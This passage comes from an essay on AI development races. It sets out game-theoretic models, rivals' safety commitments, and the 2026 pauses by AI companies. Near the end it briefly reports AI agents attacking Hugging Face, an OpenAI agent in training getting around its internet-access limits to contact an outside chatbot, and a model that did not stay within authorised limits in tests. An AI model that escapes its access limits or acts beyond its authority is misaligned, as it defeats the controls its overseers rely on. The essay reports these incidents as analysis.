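| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

AI development is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team in that position might win without cutting safety, so a cut could add risk for no gain, whereas a team that knows its rival is close can see that a small cut would decide the race. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

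AI companies can test each other's released models within days, which is bad for safety in this model of the race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion because their firms can respond to each other over time. In their model, two firms each choose a speed, from a complete stop to full speed, and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

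Two firms that care only about profit will race if the safety risk is low. If the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can limit their progress to the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress has time to build a lead before its rival responds.

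In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once how cautious to be, so no team can reward another's restraint or punish its haste. Companies that release models every few months are more like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But they also keep their best models private for a while, and that kind of delay tempts a firm to break away.

A disaster that would hurt everyone doesn't always restrain the racers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a game in which players race however large the catastrophe would be, because the harm cancels out when they compare their options. If a company is sure that its rival will release an equally dangerous model next month regardless, the danger is the same whoever goes first, so only the prize affects the company's choice. This reasoning fails when the rival would wait if the company did.

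### How much one careful company can do

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the difference between racing and restraint by modeling the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get through this period and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power each company may use for research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

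In this model, speed matters more than the amount of safety research. If the companies keep racing but each devotes 25% of its computing power to safety research, up from 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. If a single company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, so much of the benefit is lost.

The incentive to go faster is a problem for voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

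The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also considers a lower risk of 25%, at which the companies have less to gain from slowing down. The model also counts danger only until the end of the period, as if the finished AI were safe.

### When rules help and when they harm

Applying the same rule to every team doesn't always improve outcomes. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which careless teams work v times as fast as careful ones but lose everything with probability p. Teams tend to copy whichever behaviour gets better results.

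If all the teams behave alike, they share the prize equally. Careless teams reach it v times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. The teams are therefore better off all being careful than all being careless when v(1 − p) < 1, or equivalently when p > 1 − 1/v.

A careful team wins half the prize against another careful team and nothing against a careless one. A careless team that avoids a setback wins the whole prize against a careful team and half against another careless one. Across the two matchups, it wins three times as much as a careful team. So carelessness tends to spread unless 3v(1 − p) < 1, or equivalently p > 1 − 1/(3v).

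If carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the teams do better by hurrying, and a safety rule would make them worse off. Above 78%, they are careful without a rule. Between the two, all of them would prefer a careful race but end up in a careless one, so a rule helps.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same thresholds with speeds up to five times as fast. At five times the speed, rules help only when the risk is between 80% and about 93%. They can help over a wider range of risk when carelessness brings a smaller advantage.

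All this assumes that the final prize is close and far larger than what teams earn along the way. When the prize is distant, those earnings matter more and careful teams do better. Han and colleagues find that policy should then sometimes encourage more risk. People who expect a long competition for customers therefore have less reason to fear that racing will make teams careless than people who expect a single prize soon.

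Welfare in this model is the average payoff of only the teams. A government should also count harm to everyone else, which would justify a rule at lower levels of risk. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, object that the model leaves out strategy, because in it a process like natural selection determines which behaviour survives. They also think even careful developers may cause accidents when using a new technology.

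### Sharing knowledge to keep a follower out

Stafford and Trager examine whether a leading country could persuade a follower to stop racing by giving it technology. In their model, two countries accumulate discoveries, and at some unknown point one discovery produces transformative AI. The country that gets there first gains a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both. The leader may offer to share its older, tested discoveries for as long as the follower does no research of its own.

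Whether the leader and the follower accept the bargain depends on the gap between them. In one high-stakes example, both accept when the follower is two discoveries behind. If the follower is only one behind, it prefers to try to overtake. If it is three or more behind, the leader won't share because it is so likely to win. When early discoveries bring little benefit, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without a bargain.

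Paying the follower to stop may work less well than sharing discoveries. The leader would have less reason to keep paying as it pulled ahead, and the follower might anticipate this, refuse the money and race. Sharing discoveries keeps the gap constant, so the follower can always threaten to resume racing.

The precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to the first American and Soviet draft because it gave them nothing in return for forgoing the weapons. The final version promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can make nuclear weapons, and nine have made them.

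The treaty's effect is hard to isolate because many countries also rely on a nuclear-armed ally. Some research finds that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, although joining the treaty makes them less likely to start a weapons programme.

A similar bargain over AI would be harder to design, because it is harder to distinguish ordinary AI from dangerous AI than a nuclear power station from a bomb. The United States would also have to share technology with the country it is trying to stay ahead of, and China would have to give up building the most advanced AI in return.

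### People in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Every unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

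Both predictions registered in advance failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Many chose unsafe development even at 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han also found that the 338 players were more likely to choose unsafe development right after their opponent did, which was the clearest result. Players also tended to be more careful when ahead and less careful when behind, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

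The paper's title claims more than its experiment can support. Everyone played against an opponent, so the experiment can't show whether people would have played more safely without a race. Setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI company can endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Still, players copied their opponents' carelessness, as one would expect if haste spreads between rivals.

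### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Companies' safety policies take competitors into account. Anthropic's original policy gave many people the impression that it would pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough, whatever others did. Semafor reported at the time that the version that took effect on February 24, 2026 no longer promises a pause unless Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect that July, still has the policy's appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

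The research organisation GovAI writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's main reason was that the risk depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This reasoning is very close to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the size of a leader's lead limits how safe it can be.

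Race pressure isn't the only explanation for Anthropic's policy change. GovAI also reports Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit how capable its models were, because doing so could have triggered expensive precautions or a pause. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, adds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its main commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. On this account, Anthropic gave up less than people thought, though it accepts the blame for the misunderstanding.

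OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause, which allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause gives competitors some influence over how careful OpenAI is, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI has weakened its safeguards.

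Pete Hegseth, the US Defense Secretary, ordered the armed forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson, who quote the order, warn that a race encourages people to hand decisions to machines because machines are faster. Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission. Rendall and colleagues note that automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

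### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped work several times in 2026, which suggests that racing does not always make them less careful. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. That month Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

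In September, an OpenAI agent in training got around the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, said it would pause other training and testing that involved tools for its most capable models, and promised to resume only with better safeguards. Days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic later released a stronger model of its own, Claude Fable 5.2.

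The companies gave something up when they made these decisions, but most of the decisions followed incidents. They show that a company in a race will stop for a danger it has seen. The models of racing are mostly about dangers that nobody has seen yet, which are much easier to dismiss. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may also have made commercial sense, because few businesses want an agent that ignores its instructions.

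Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing AI development before a disaster. He wanted AI companies to host outside evaluators, then coordinate how fast they advance, and finally countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Fudenberg and Koh report that Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk also voiced support for slowing down. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead.

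Anthropic went further on November 30. Amodei announced that the company would delay pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training) of its next frontier model from November to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei also called for laws that would require outside testing, limit recursive self-improvement and control the pace of development.

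Accounts of Anthropic's decision differ. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. That could be a bigger immediate sacrifice than a pause in training, since a company that postpones training its next model can still sell the ones it has finished.

Six weeks is a substantial delay when, as Amodei said, leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it would be giving up half its lead. Yet HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company's recently listed shares rose 8%. Shares rise for many reasons, but investors who thought a few weeks would decide a winner-take-all race should have been alarmed.

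The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, was already criticising Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of other reports. The summary also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy before listing its shares. If that is right, the policy still has some effect without the old promise to pause.

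### Does a careful leader make the race safer?

Anthropic defends competing by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for careful companies to be in front. A leader can do more testing, study the most capable models and influence what governments and other companies do. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic commented after the White House Accord that "you can't do safety from second place".

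The critic Nathan Calvin answered by listing things Anthropic had done that look like racing, including computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on speeding up AI research and its weaker promise to pause. Amodei replied by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety or security. It had delayed its Mythos model, filtered biological information aggressively, refused to sell to companies based in China and supported SB 53, the narrower safety law that California passed after the governor vetoed SB 1047. Thezvi agrees that these were sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced some of them. Both lists can be accurate, because a company that wants to lead for the sake of safety will do some of what any racing company does.

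In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a more careful company can raise the risk of disaster by entering the race. Suppose two companies have capabilities of 1 and 0.5, and everyone's enmity is 1. The leader is ahead by 0.5, so it can hold its safety at 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. A more careful company then enters with a capability of 1.2. Its lead is only 0.2, so to win it can't raise its safety above 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If it insisted on complete safety instead, it would lose and the chance would return to 50%.

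With a capability of 1.8, the newcomer would lead by 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%. A careful developer therefore helps if it gets far enough ahead to give up some of its lead for safety, but it can do harm if it only makes the race closer. Leads among American companies are small and change often, which is a reason to doubt that a careful company could get far enough ahead.

The calculation leaves out what may be the newcomer's most useful contribution, its influence on others. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's outside evaluators is an example of one company's precaution spreading to another. The example is modest, since evaluators don't slow anybody down by themselves and OpenAI was under pressure from its own incidents. Anthropic's promise was easy to copy because it required little sacrifice, so Anthropic might also have had some of this influence from second place.

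### Race pressure or ordinary haste?

A company with no competitors would also want to release its products quickly, because money is worth more this year than next. A rushed safety test therefore doesn't prove that a race caused the rush, just as the Apollo 1 fire doesn't prove that the race to the Moon made NASA careless.

Arbel and Tokson suggest that a national race could make companies less careful either by putting real pressure on them or by giving them a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety when they already wanted to. The difference matters for policy because an agreement with China would relieve real pressure, but a company that was hurrying to please investors would lose only its excuse.

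Gan attributes most of the speed of a race to the contest for first place. In the model, a company putting half of its computing power into research passes up a large benefit, because one more month of delay would reduce its total hazard (the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe) by 0.083. Impatience for profit and the fact that each company bears only part of the harm it risks justify giving up less than a tenth of that reduction. But Gan assumed the racing speed and then made the contest strong enough to explain it, so any speed caused by overconfidence or a boss who likes to move fast would also be counted as competition.

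Records of how long companies test their models would be better evidence. If testing times shrink after a rival's release, but not after an equally large rise in customer demand, competition is the likelier cause. Comparing how testing times change after releases by DeepSeek or Moonshot with how they change after Google's could show whether the pressure comes from China or from other American companies. Independent evaluators working inside the companies could record when managers drop a safety test and the reason they give. It would also help if OpenAI kept its promise to announce any adjustment to its safeguards.

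Companies' reactions to common rules also help show why they cut corners. A company that does so only because its rivals do should welcome a rule that binds all of them, while one rushing to earn revenue should resist it. Amodei's call for binding laws is consistent with real race pressure, although such laws might also suit a company that is already ahead. The opposition to SB 1047 looks more like ordinary commercial interest, since the bill would have covered the opponents' American competitors as well.

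Anthropic has said it may extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If a competitor releases a much stronger model in the meantime and Anthropic then starts training with the safety work unfinished, race pressure will be the most likely explanation.
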